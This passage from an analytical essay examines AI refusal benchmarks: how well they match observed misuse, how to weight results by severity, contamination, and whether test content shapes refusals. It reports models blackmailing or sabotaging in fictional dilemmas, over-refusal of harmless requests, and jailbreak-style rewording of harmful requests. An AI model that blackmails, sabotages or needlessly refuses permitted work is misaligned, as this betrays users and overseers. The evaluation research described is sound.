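| Suicide and self-harm | Underrepresented in the older datasets; 1,000 items in AILuminate | 5 | Not one of the seven areas | Lawsuits, such as the 2025 California case |
| Explosives and violent attacks | 24 bomb requests in AdvBench | 2 on violent crimes | 18 pages on conventional weapons | Las Vegas and Palm Springs |
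| Biological weapons | 30 public items in FORTRESS; specialist tests | 0 for all indiscriminate weapons | 10 pages on biological misuse | No attack in these records |

Fraud is the clearest example of why one record isn't enough. A designer who looked only at the log sample might drop it, but OpenAI has exposed several scams and the FBI has warned the public about one of them. Child sexual exploitation, by contrast, accounts for many log requests and many finished videos but has no section in Anthropic's report, probably because companies usually have separate teams handle such material and report it to the authorities.

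Anthropic's report devotes 30 pages to surveillance, including systems built to identify and monitor dissidents, yet surveillance isn't one of AILuminate's 12 hazards. The closest hazard is privacy, but a test item about one person's private details is a poor substitute for a request to build a system that monitors thousands of people.

### Should benchmarks match observed misuse?

The argument for matching benchmark examples to records of actual use is that the harms have real victims. For example, elderly people who had lost money to one scam then encountered another that offered to recover it. Benchmark designers who rely on their imagination or on older datasets can easily miss such harms. The records also show how people word their requests, which Golchin and Wetter could not establish from AdvBench alone.

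However, a benchmark that matched the record of past cases would contain almost nothing about catastrophes, and a short record is weak evidence about rare events. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mass-casualty attack with a model's help had a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill a million people. The expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, but there would be a 97% chance of seeing no attack in three years. The same problem applies to any harm that is both rare and very large.

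The record of misuse also depends on the safeguards that the benchmarks are supposed to test. If models reliably refuse to help with biological weapons, successful misuse will be rare, and a designer who dropped the subject for that reason would stop testing the safeguard that kept it rare. Past misuse is also a weaker guide to current risk because the people in these abuse reports mostly used models less capable than the best ones now available.

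A lack of recorded cases shouldn't justify testing for any harm a designer can imagine, though, because the record would be just as empty if the danger didn't exist. The case for including biological weapons rests on other evidence, such as the expert-written tests and the trials with people, and a designer who wants to add another unprecedented harm should have to offer similar evidence.

Ignoring observed misuse also matters more for some harms than for others. For child sexual exploitation and self-harm, a model often needs to recognize the request itself, so a benchmark that omits these subjects misses failures that a refusal test could have found. For fraud and influence operations, a refusal test can catch the fake bar card or the forged document, but most of the work consisted of requests that a good model should fulfill. For example, a hundred test items closely based on the Cambodian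 romance scam would mostly test whether the model refuses to translate.

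## Weighting test results by frequency and severity

A benchmark that mirrors everyday misuse can't also measure much about catastrophes, but an evaluator can test each kind of harm separately and then decide how much each result should count. Most benchmarks instead average over all the items, which still weights each kind of harm by the number of items it has.

### The weights in an ordinary average

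Suppose a benchmark has $N$ items, $n_c$ of them about harm $c$, and a model refuses a share $r_c$ of those. Its overall refusal rate is

$$R=\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\,r_c$$

The fraction $n_c/N$ is a weight. If 90 of 100 items test one harm and ten test another, the first counts nine times as much, whether or not anyone thinks it matters that much more. AILuminate gives every hazard the same number of items, which is also a weighting because it makes them count equally.

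The alternative is to weight each harm by the damage it would do, by multiplying the four components of risk described earlier. Expected harm per query is

$$H=\sum_c p_c\,(1-r_c)\,u_c\,s_c$$

- $p_c$ is prevalence, the share of all queries to the model that are requests of this kind.
- $1-r_c$ is the probability that the model doesn't refuse. Where a judge has measured how often the model gives the harmful answer, that figure is better.
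- $u_c$ is uplift, as a difference in probability, averaged over everyone who asks, including people who would never act.
- $s_c$ is severity, in a unit that applies to every category, such as deaths or dollars.

The first three are plain numbers between 0 and 1 (uplift could be negative if an answer misled an attacker), so $H$ is measured in units of harm per query. Multiplying uplift by severity gives the expected harm per answer.

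An invented example shows how far the two methods can diverge.

| | Stock items | High-consequence items |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 90 | 10 |
| Model A refuses | 99% | 50% |
| Model B refuses | 90% | 95% |
| Prevalence | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Harm per answer | 1 unit | 10,000 units |

Model A has an overall refusal rate of 94.1% and model B 90.5%, so A looks safer. Their expected harm per query is

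$$H_A = 0.001\times0.01\times1 + 0.000001\times0.50\times10{,}000 \approx 0.0050$$

$$H_B = 0.001\times0.10\times1 + 0.000001\times0.05\times10{,}000 = 0.0006$$

A does about eight times as much expected harm as B, even though high-consequence requests are a thousand times rarer. The figure of 10,000 units could be much lower without changing which model is safer. The two models tie at 200 units, and A is safer only below that.

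The ordinary average is more sensitive to the designer's mix of items. If the designer had written 17 high-consequence items instead of ten and kept the total at 100, B would have come out narrowly ahead, with no change in either model.

Weighting makes the overall result less precise. In this example, the high-consequence harm carries ten times the weight of the stock harm but has only ten items, so the weighted result is about as precise as an average over 12 equally weighted items. An evaluator who plans to weight the results should therefore write more items for the harms that will count most.

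Weighting can also change how real models rank. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), an updated version of AIR-Bench 2024, scored replies from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. Grok 4.3 averaged 0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.64. But Llama scored higher on weapons (0.85 against 0.76) and on child sexual abuse (0.83 against 0.50), so anyone who gave those two subjects most of the weight would rank Llama above Grok. The weapons scores are imprecise because the test used two prompts per category in each of four languages. If there are still six weapons categories, as in 2024, the test had 12 distinct weapons prompts.

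In the same test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 because moderation filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The formula therefore gives zero expected harm however the evaluator weights the subjects. But blocking all 12 weapons prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, so the expected harm could still be large when the harm is severe. For severe harms, it makes more sense to use that upper limit in the formula than the observed rate of zero.

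### A published attempt at weighting by frequency

Few benchmarks supply the inputs for the formula. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 14 graded severity and justified the grades. Of all 210, 94% acknowledged some uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

They also tried out part of the formula. They took refusal rates from *AIR-Bench 2024* and its public leaderboard, and prevalences from *WildChat* (2024), which reports how often OpenAI's moderation tool flagged conversations in the chat log of the same name. Multiplying prevalence by $1-r_c$ gives the expected number of unrefused requests.

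The summary table in the paper's main text covers one model, evidently Claude 3 Haiku. It contains a mistake, because the results for violence and sexual content don't follow from the inputs beside them. The last three columns below are unrefused requests per 100,000 queries.

| Subject | Prevalence | Refusal rate, as printed | Result, as printed | Result from those inputs | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
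| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate | 0.14% | 95.1% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 80.6% | 1,150 | 153 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 84.8% | 120 | 901 | 1,150 |

The prevalences and refusal rates in the summary table give about 0.0015 unrefused requests per query for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content, but the printed results are 0.0115 and 0.0012. According to the full table in the appendix, Haiku refused 80.6% of the sexual requests and 84.8% of the violent ones, so the summary table swaps the refusal rates and results for the two subjects but lists their prevalences correctly. After correction, unrefused sexual requests are nearly ten times as common as violent ones, although the refusal rates are similar. Yu and colleagues draw the same conclusion, but a reader who saw only the summary table would conclude that unrefused violent requests are more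 common.

They also say that this weighting preserves the ranking of models, which is true within one subject but not necessarily for the total. On a plain average of the four subjects, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1% of requests and Llama 3 8B refused 82.9%. Weighted by prevalence, Opus did not refuse about 20 requests per 1,000 queries, compared with about 14 for Llama. Sexual content makes up most of both totals, and Llama refused more of it.

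The inputs are also less precise than their decimals suggest, even apart from the limits of chat logs. *AIR-Bench 2024* counts a reply as a refusal only if it gets full marks, so $1-r_c$ includes evasive replies that helped nobody. The categories don't quite match either, so the calculation combines the refusal rate for one kind of request with the frequency of another. AIR-Bench's hate category includes harassment, which *WildChat* lists separately at 0.70%, and adding it could raise the prevalence for hate sixfold. AIR-Bench's violence category includes weapons, while a moderation tool that flags violent text will mostly catch other things, such as gory fiction.

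Yu and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration rather than an estimate of risk, and it succeeds as a demonstration. But weighting by frequency alone would be a mistake. Haiku left about a thousand sexual requests unrefused for every one about self-harm. Many of the sexual requests were presumably for lawful erotic fiction, and one reply encouraging a suicide plausibly does more damage than a thousand erotic stories.

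### From frequency to damage

In a second exercise, Yu and colleagues estimated damage in dollars. They imagined a chatbot with 1,000 daily users and asked how much copyright liability it might create in a year:

- 3.65 million queries a year
- 1% of them attempts to get around the model's safeguards, which they used as a stand-in for copyright requests
- a 0.6% failure rate for GPT-4 Turbo on HarmBench's copyright items
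- a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, from the ratio of US copyright suits to takedown notices
- a typical award of $31,591

The product is about $13,800, which they round to $10,000. Replacing the typical award with the low or high end of their range ($345 or $2.9 million) changes the product to about $150 or $1.3 million. Severity alone therefore makes the result uncertain by a factor of more than 8,000, even with a decade of court awards for this harm.

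The estimate is probably too low in one respect. Expected harm depends on the ordinary average award, but $31,591 is the average on a logarithmic scale, which is closer to the median and much lower than the ordinary average when a few awards are enormous. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed data, the ordinary average would be about 13 times higher, and the yearly liability would be around $180,000. Using the logarithmic average would understate harm far more for pandemics or terrorism, where rare extremes account for most of the expected damage.

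Comparisons between models also depend on whether harm is measured in total or per conversation. In a test of how chatbots respond to US teenagers in distress, Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations about suicide attempts was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, though 12.5% of each model's replies fell below the "good" mark. The gap comes from the number of users, since they assumed that ChatGPT reaches 59% of these teenagers and Claude 3%. Dividing each total by the model's number of conversations gives about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Sonnet 5, so GPT-5.6 Sol did better by that measure. The total is useful for deciding which company's failures to fix first, but someone choosing between the models needs the figure per conversation.

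### Severity scales

To use a severity scale in the formula, an evaluator has to know how much worse each level is than the one below it, but most scales give only the order. Yu and colleagues recommend that designers state whether their levels are equal steps, multiples or thresholds for catastrophe. They also recommend that designers justify the levels with research or an outside framework instead of their own judgment or a language model's. They cite established scales for software vulnerabilities and physical injuries as examples.

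Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) built *SafeRBench*, a benchmark for models that reason before they answer, from 24,750 harmful requests in public sources. They first had GPT-3.5, an old and cheap model, label each request as low, medium or high risk. People then filtered the requests and removed duplicates, and five reviewers checked random samples. The final set has 1,128 requests, spread evenly across the three risk levels.

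On high-risk requests, models raised more objections in their reasoning and gave answers that were harder to carry out, but a larger share of their answers contained the most harmful content. An overall average would not have shown these differences between risk levels.

The labels may not measure severity. Under the rubric, a request is low risk if it concerns an individual and lacks practical detail, but medium risk if it targets a group. A vague request about killing one person could therefore rank below a vague request to insult a minority. The labels also reflect the user's intent and how actionable the request is. Both affect the probability of harm, so multiplying the labels by uplift would partly count that probability twice.

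Gao and colleagues report that people and a model agreed on risk levels 97.7% of the time. This is limited support for the labels, because the check used GPT-4o rather than GPT-3.5, and people only had to say which of two texts was riskier, so someone guessing would be right half the time. Even perfect agreement on the order wouldn't show whether a high-risk request is three times as bad as a low-risk one or 3,000 times.

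The same problem affects *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark that combines images and text. GPT-4o scored the severity of the benchmark's items from 0 to 10, with 7 to 10 for "lethal or catastrophic consequences", so one death and a million deaths can differ by at most three points. Because the benchmark averages these scores, a failure rated 10 counts the same as ten failures rated 1. In the invented example above, model B was safer only if the second harm was more than 200 times as bad as the first. Scores from 1 to 10 can differ by at most a factor of 10, so model A would be rated safer however deadly the second harm was.

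OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses a four-level scale that combines severity and likelihood. In the paper's summary of the levels, an answer is rated negligible if harm is extremely unlikely and high if the worst case is severe. An answer with a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe fits both descriptions, and people disagree most about such answers.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, come closest to the full formula. For each of 2,400 hazardous science questions, their score is

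$$S=H_q\cdot R\cdot\frac{E+N}{8}$$

$H_q$ is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5, and $R$ is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise. $E$ is how executable the answer is and $N$ is how much it adds to public information, each rated from 1 to 4. To rate $N$, a program splits the answer into separate claims and searches the web for each one. The rating also depends on how hard the claims would be to assemble.

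A model that refuses fewer questions can still have a lower average harm score. GPT-5.4 refused 18.8% of the questions and Kimi K2.5 refused 34.3%, but GPT-5.4 had the lower average harm score (1.44 against 1.80) because its answers were less useful to an attacker. Among the 19 ordinary chat models, OpenAI's o3 gave some of the most harmful answers, but it refused 82.2% of the questions and had the lowest average harm score.

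The severity levels come from a rule that combines the user's apparent intent with legal control lists. Three language models applied the rule and voted. On a sample of 360 questions, their labels matched the experts' 91.4% of the time and were never off by more than one level. This is good evidence that models can apply the rule, but the rule is crude because its strictest legal tier groups the most tightly controlled chemical weapons with Schedule I drugs under US law, such as LSD.

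Adding $E$ and $N$ is also questionable. A useless answer that contains only common knowledge still gets a quarter of the maximum. At the highest severity level it scores 1.25, while the most useful possible answer at the lowest level scores only 1.0. If an answer adds nothing, its expected harm should be zero at any severity.

### Are severity and uplift too uncertain to multiply?

Many people are reluctant to multiply numbers this uncertain. The results of the largest laboratory trial of novices were consistent with a model either reducing their chances of success or more than doubling them, and nobody knows within a factor of ten how many people an engineered pathogen would kill. Multiplying guesses compounds their errors, yet the result may look scientific. A developer could also choose inputs that make its own model look safer. In the invented example, the maker of model A would only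 have to argue that the second harm should count as 150 units.

An unweighted average has the same problem, because it also assigns weights, and nobody has to justify them. In the example, it gives the stock harm nine times the weight of the high-consequence harm, without any evidence. This is a reason to distrust the average, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate of severity more reliable.

Splitting harm into parts seems to make people's judgments more consistent. Li, Xiong and colleagues had three doctoral students in the relevant field rate each of 173 answers. The students' agreement on overall harmfulness was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their agreement was 0.81 on how executable an answer was and 0.77 on how much it added to public information. Much of the disagreement about overall harmfulness apparently came from how the students combined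 these two ratings, though they could all have been wrong in the same way.

Evaluators can handle the remaining uncertainty with ranges. Suppose the 90% ranges for the prevalence, uplift and severity of the high-consequence harm each run from a tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate, and the errors are independent. The errors partly cancel, so the product is uncertain by a factor of about 54 in either direction, rather than 1,000. Model B is safer unless the product is more than 50 times too high, which has about a 5% chance. With much wider ranges, or if the same overconfident experts supplied all three estimates, evaluators might not be able to rank the models from the test results.

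An evaluator can assume even less about severity by reporting a break-even value. Given the stated prevalences, B is safer if answering a high-consequence request does more than 200 times as much harm as answering a stock request. Readers who would never agree on a severity estimate may still agree on whether the ratio is above 200.

Another option is to report harms separately and let readers weigh them. *MPIB* (2026), a test of medical chatbots under attack, reports the rates of severe harm and of moderate or worse harm, because the two don't always change together. When attackers planted instructions in material the model read, many of the additional failures were only moderate. Severity grades can also show harms that a pass rate misses. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a defense for AI agents cut the measured success of attacks to zero, but in one test run (2% of the total) the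 agent still took a harmful action rated level 4 on the severity scale.

Separate grades help less if the grading standard ignores severity. MLCommons's results page for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows a grade for each hazard next to the overall rating, but the grade boundaries differ between hazards because they depend on how reference models performed. A model can get "Very Good" on hate only if at most 5.6% of its answers break the rules, while the limit for indiscriminate weapons is 12.2%. The weapons limit is presumably higher because the reference models did worse there, which is a poor reason to be more lenient about weapons of mass destruction.

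For catastrophic harms, a hard limit is probably better than a weight. A developer might require a model to refuse at least 99% of requests for serious help with a biological weapon, and hold back any model that fails, whatever its average score. The developer then doesn't have to estimate whether an attack would kill one million people or ten million, and good results on harassment can't offset a failure on weapons. Setting the limit still requires a judgment about risk, but people can debate that judgment openly.

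Most benchmarks fall far short of what is needed to test a hard limit. To show with 95% confidence that a model refuses at least 99% of such requests, an evaluator would need 299 independent items and a refusal on every one. Ten refusals out of ten show, with the same confidence, only that the true rate is above about 74%. The items would also have to ask for information that gives real uplift, or the model could meet the limit without withholding anything that matters. The developer would also need a limit on over-refusal, or a model could pass by refusing every biology question.

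## Whether test content shapes what models learn to refuse

A benchmark can affect a model itself, as well as how people judge it, because developers use the tests too. A developer might train on the test items or close copies, build training data from the same list of harms, or train several versions of a model and release the one with the best score. In each case, the model could end up weaker on harms the benchmark's designers left out.

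Test content plausibly shapes what models learn to refuse, but this is hard to establish. Models refuse requests on some subjects more reliably than on others, but that pattern has several possible causes, and companies disclose little about the data they use for safety training.

### Training on test items

Contamination, or training a model on test questions, can greatly raise its scores in mathematics and science. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two copies of a model, one trained on 15,000 ordinary examples and the other on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of six complete tests. The second copy averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% for the first. On one mathematics test, it also beat a copy trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples.

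Refusal tests are a little different, because a harmful request on a web page usually comes without a refusal for the model to imitate, so a leak may have little effect. The risk is greater in safety training, where developers pair harmful requests with refusals. A model trained on a test item this way learns to refuse it, but its score no longer shows how it would handle a request it hadn't seen.

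*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared a body of safety training data with the harmful requests in three test sets. The training data overlapped with 2 of AdvBench's 520 items, 3 of 200 from XSTest, and 196 of 1,000 from BeaverTails, 185 of them word for word. BeaverTails is the most likely to overlap because its creators designed it for safety training, as *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) notes. *Similar Models Learn Differently* dropped the overlapping BeaverTails items from its results.

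If a model refused every leaked item and 80% of the others, an overlap of 19.6% would raise its refusal rate from 80% to about 84%. The AdvBench overlap could add at most 0.4 points.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a Brazilian Portuguese model, reports overlap in 73 test items (0.49% of the total) but none in the safety and over-refusal tests. Of the 73 matches, 26 were legal boilerplate, such as the name of a statute, so a search for matching text can count trivial matches. It can also miss a reworded request with the same meaning, which is a bigger problem for a set as repetitive as AdvBench.

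Researchers can write new requests when public ones may already have been in a model's original training data. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) does this to check its method for detecting whether someone has trained a model to comply with harmful requests. The method still worked on 98 harmful requests that the researchers wrote themselves, so leaked data probably doesn't explain its results on public data.

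Contamination probably affects some subjects more than others. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that easy test items are more likely to appear word for word in training data than hard ones, which specialists write and fewer people circulate. The paper covers tests of ability, but the same should hold for refusals. An AdvBench item that other researchers copied into StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench has had more chances to leak than a private virology question. Contamination would therefore make models look especially good at refusing stock examples.

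*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on close imitations of a test in which a model could blackmail or sabotage someone to achieve its goal. The test uses fictional dilemmas rather than harmful requests. Anthropic generated tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure, and trained no other production model on scenarios of this kind.

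### Training data built from the same categories

A model can also learn a benchmark's categories without training on any of its test items. WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, two datasets for safety guards (separate models that check requests and replies), each supply both training and test examples. WildGuardMix's test examples cover 13 categories of harm, and Aegis 2.0 has 14. A guard trained and tested on the same dataset could get an excellent score even if it fails on every harm outside that dataset's categories. *When Refusal Looks Safe* therefore also uses BeaverTails, which has different content and labels, as an outside check.

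Using the same data for both testing and training seems to be common. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) says there is no clear boundary between alignment benchmarks and datasets for further training, and that researchers can adapt some of the benchmarks for training.

Chatbot developers and benchmark designers both draw on usage policies, so a model's training data and a benchmark can have the same categories and gaps without either being based on the other. In that case, adding a missing harm to the benchmark would expose the model's weakness, but the model wouldn't change unless the developer acted on the result.

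### Choosing between versions by their scores

Test content can influence a model even if none of it enters the training data. In the earlier example of models A and B, a developer who compared overall refusal rates would release A, which is expected to do about eight times as much harm as B.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested something close to this. They had AI agents invent training methods, try them on a small model and use benchmark scores to improve them. The agents knew which benchmarks they were scored on but never saw the test items. In one experiment, three teams of eight agents worked on Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model. The teams differed only in the benchmark used to score them: HarmBench for one, JailbreakBench for another and StrongREJECT for the third.

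Chen and colleagues measured progress as the share of the gap between the original score $s_0$ and a perfect score that a method closed:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

The best method from the median agent closed 69.3% of the gap between the starting score and 1.0 on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, would close half the gap. But when the researchers tested each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks that the team hadn't used, the average score changed by no more than 0.03. For every team, the score rose on one of these benchmarks and fell on the other two.

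The experiment also shows that a model can easily score well on harmful requests by refusing indiscriminately. The researchers disqualified any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the disqualified methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the others. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, and a developer who looked only at the harmful-request score might have chosen it.

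Agents got better results when the tests were broader. In the main experiments, they had to improve on several benchmarks at once, and for all ten safety problems, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never used. Choosing methods by score can therefore produce real improvements if the tests are varied enough.

These results are strong evidence that optimizing for one benchmark can produce a fix that doesn't carry over to others, but weaker evidence about the choice of harms. JailbreakBench and HarmBench share some items, so they cover many of the same subjects. In the main experiments, the jailbreak benchmarks also used different attacks. If the same was true for the single-benchmark teams, their methods may have failed on other benchmarks because the attack was new, even where the harm was familiar.

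It is also unclear how often leading companies choose models by public benchmark scores. The industry developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* said they relied on their own evaluations instead. That would weaken the influence of public benchmarks, though a private test with a narrow mix of harms could affect what models learn to refuse in the same way.

### Familiar subjects and wording

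If test content shapes refusals, models should refuse familiar requests more reliably than unfamiliar ones that are just as dangerous. Some results described earlier fit this prediction. Models in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot refused requests about explosives far more often than those about improvised chemical weapons. GPT-4.1 could refuse everything in AdvBench but gave harmful answers to half of SOSBench's more technical requests.

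Wording seems to matter even more. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter tested ten models, which complied on average with 3.86% of AdvBench requests as written and 87.54% of versions without the openly incriminating wording. The two versions differed in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of that wording alone. But a gap this large is hard to explain if the models were mainly judging what the user wanted to do.

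Golchin and Wetter also argue that the same kind of language affects companies' internal tests and training methods. This is plausible, since AdvBench, HarmBench and their main derivatives had more than 5,700 citations combined. However, a model could learn to associate certain words with refusal from training examples unrelated to these benchmarks. People who write examples of harmful requests for training probably use incriminating language for the same reason benchmark designers do, because it makes the harm obvious.

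Even on a single subject, refusals can depend on how researchers built the requests. *Safety for Whom?* tested two sets of political requests made with an earlier and a later version of the same process, and only the later version controlled the length of the requests. Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 13.2% of the earlier set and 9.5% of the later one. Another open model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, refused 6.4% and 4.3%. The paper gives no margins of error, but both refusal rates fell by roughly a third.

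### Harmless requests with alarming words

A model that reacts to words instead of meaning is likely to also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest checks for this with 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless lookalikes. A typical lookalike uses a violent word in an innocent sense. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page covers 81 models and lists the test as saturated.

Recent models make few mistakes on this test. In *Safety for Whom?*, before any extra training, Qwen3-8B refused 2.0% of the harmless requests (about five) and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 0.8% (about two). R1-Distill-Qwen-7B may simply refuse less of everything, rather than being better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. On other tests, it gave unsafe answers to an average of 58.3% of harmful requests, compared with 26.3% for Qwen3-8B.

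Results are much worse on OR-Bench-Hard, the difficult part of another over-refusal test, OR-Bench. *Membrane* (2026) tested a safety guard that wrongly blocked 16.0% of harmless requests on XSTest and 56.9% on OR-Bench-Hard. Two other guards, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, had low error rates on XSTest but refused about three-quarters of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Llama Guard 3 did better on OR-Bench-Hard but blocked the fewest harmful XSTest requests of the five guards compared.

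Good results on XSTest are therefore poor evidence that a system has stopped reacting to alarming words. Developers may have fixed the kind of mistake that XSTest made well known. Alternatively, OR-Bench-Hard's requests may just be more difficult, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

*Membrane* compares the same guard with and without a memory of contrasting cases, changing nothing else. With the memory, the guard wrongly blocked only 9.1% of harmless requests on XSTest and 33.5% on OR-Bench-Hard, while the share of XSTest's harmful requests it blocked barely changed (89.7%, up from 89.5%). Other people had written both tests, so the improvement wasn't limited to the researchers' own examples. The result shows that a better choice of examples can change which requests a system blocks. However, the guard uses this memory while it is running, so the comparison doesn't show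 what would happen if a developer trained a model on similar contrasts.

Safety training can also produce odd refusals. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that SafeLM, a model trained for safety from the start, declined to design a diaper advertisement because it wouldn't help with anything about children's products. One reply is weak evidence, but the model seems to have learned to avoid a subject without learning which requests about it are dangerous.

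### How far safety training carries over

The mix of harms in the training data would matter less if a model that learned to refuse to help with fraud also learned to refuse to help with weapons. Evidence that refusal carries over in this way is mixed, and some of the best evidence concerns a model's own misconduct rather than its answers to harmful requests.

Kutasov and colleagues started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of their fictional dilemmas. They trained it on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in similar dilemmas, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example replies also contained good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

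Training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement with about 1/28 as much data. These examples were quite unlike the test, in which the model itself had to act. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior, whereas training on the test-like dilemmas had not reduced misbehavior in separate audits.

The quality of the training replies mattered a great deal. When the researchers kept the same subjects but skipped the step in which Claude revised its advice to follow Anthropic's principles more closely, the rate of misbehavior rose to 19%. If refusals work similarly, a developer might gain more by explaining why a request is dangerous than by adding another category of harm. But refusing a user's harmful request is a different task from choosing not to blackmail someone, so this needs testing.

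Anthropic has seen a similar pattern in released models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like dilemmas, and the model almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. This comparison is less convincing than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

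Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He is in a good position to know, but this is his overall judgment, not an experiment that outsiders can check. It is also compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carried over well and some hardly at all.

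Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from safety training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. A list of the harms in the safety data is therefore not enough to predict how a model will behave.

The content of safety training data may also affect how long the training's effects last. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that safeguards survived fine-tuning better when the original safety data was less similar to the fine-tuning data. Two models with the same benchmark score could therefore differ in safety after customers fine-tune them.

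### Other explanations for uneven refusals

In the tests by Timm and colleagues, the outer filters of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol blocked most technical biology requests but few or none about explosives. The companies seem to have concentrated their filters on the harms they considered most severe. If they had followed AdvBench, they would have filtered explosives first. The models behind the filters may still have learned from stock examples, since both refused nearly all the requests about explosives.

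Some subjects are also more ambiguous than others. Many people have good reasons to ask about knives, so a model that answers most of those questions may be following a sensible policy. Biology models' errors on BioTIER tended to occur near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests. But ambiguity is a poor explanation for Grok 4.5's failures on technical requests, because the model recognized or blocked nearly all of those requests when asked to label them.

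Training data can also be scarce for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. Experts who can write realistic weapons requests are expensive, and the law restricts work on child sexual abuse material. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of Claude 4's misconduct to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, while the failures occurred when the model worked independently with software tools. The gap arose without a bad benchmark, but a benchmark made up of ordinary conversations would not have revealed it.

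Benchmarks may resemble what models refuse because people everywhere find the same things alarming, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out. Researchers put bomb requests in benchmarks because the danger is obvious, and the people who write training data include them for the same reason. Models would then refuse bomb requests especially reliably even if no developer had looked at AdvBench.

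### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could separate these explanations by training copies of one model on sets of requests that differ only in the harms they cover. Each set would need the same number of refusals, in the same style, and the same harmless requests. Writers who hadn't seen the training sets would then write the test. The copies must run without outside filters and must come from the same starting point, because Li, Wichers and colleagues showed how much earlier training can matter.

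The table gives invented results for one copy trained to refuse fraud and another trained to refuse help with weapons.

| Training set | Refuses new fraud requests | Refuses new weapons requests | Refuses new surveillance requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 92% | 78% | 65% |
| Weapons | 84% | 94% | 60% |

Let $R_{ij}$ be the refusal rate of the copy trained on harm $i$ when tested on harm $j$, with $F$ for fraud and $W$ for weapons. The average advantage of having trained on the tested harm is

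$$\Delta=\frac{(R_{FF}-R_{WF})+(R_{WW}-R_{FW})}{2}$$

In this example, it is $(8+16)/2=12$ percentage points. If fraud requests were more ambiguous, both copies would refuse fewer of them, and that effect would cancel out. If one copy refused more of everything, that would cancel out too. A result near zero would mean the models had learned to refuse harmful requests in general, and the choice between fraud and weapons hardly mattered.

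The surveillance column measures how well each kind of training carries over to a harm that neither training set included. To test the effect of a benchmark's composition more directly, researchers could train one copy of the model on a set with AdvBench's mix of subjects and another on a set with a more even mix, then test both on several harms missing from both sets. They should also test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to check that a higher refusal rate isn't just over-refusal.

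Such an experiment would need about 200 independent requests per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 80% and 90%. Researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can give different results. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* used five runs for each condition.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close in one respect, because it varied the benchmark and tested the results elsewhere. But their teams chose their own training data, and the benchmarks differed in more than the harms they covered. Kutasov and colleagues ran another partial version, in which they kept the harmful requests the same but added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions. This led to a small but significant improvement on the blackmail and sabotage tests, which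 shows that the setting of a request can matter even when the harm doesn't change.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) sorted AdvBench's requests into categories and used requests from one category to find and remove the parts of a model involved in harmful answers. The researchers then tested the model on a different category from another dataset, after checking by hand that the two didn't overlap. They concluded that different types of harm share a mechanism, which is evidence against the idea that a model has to learn about each harm separately.

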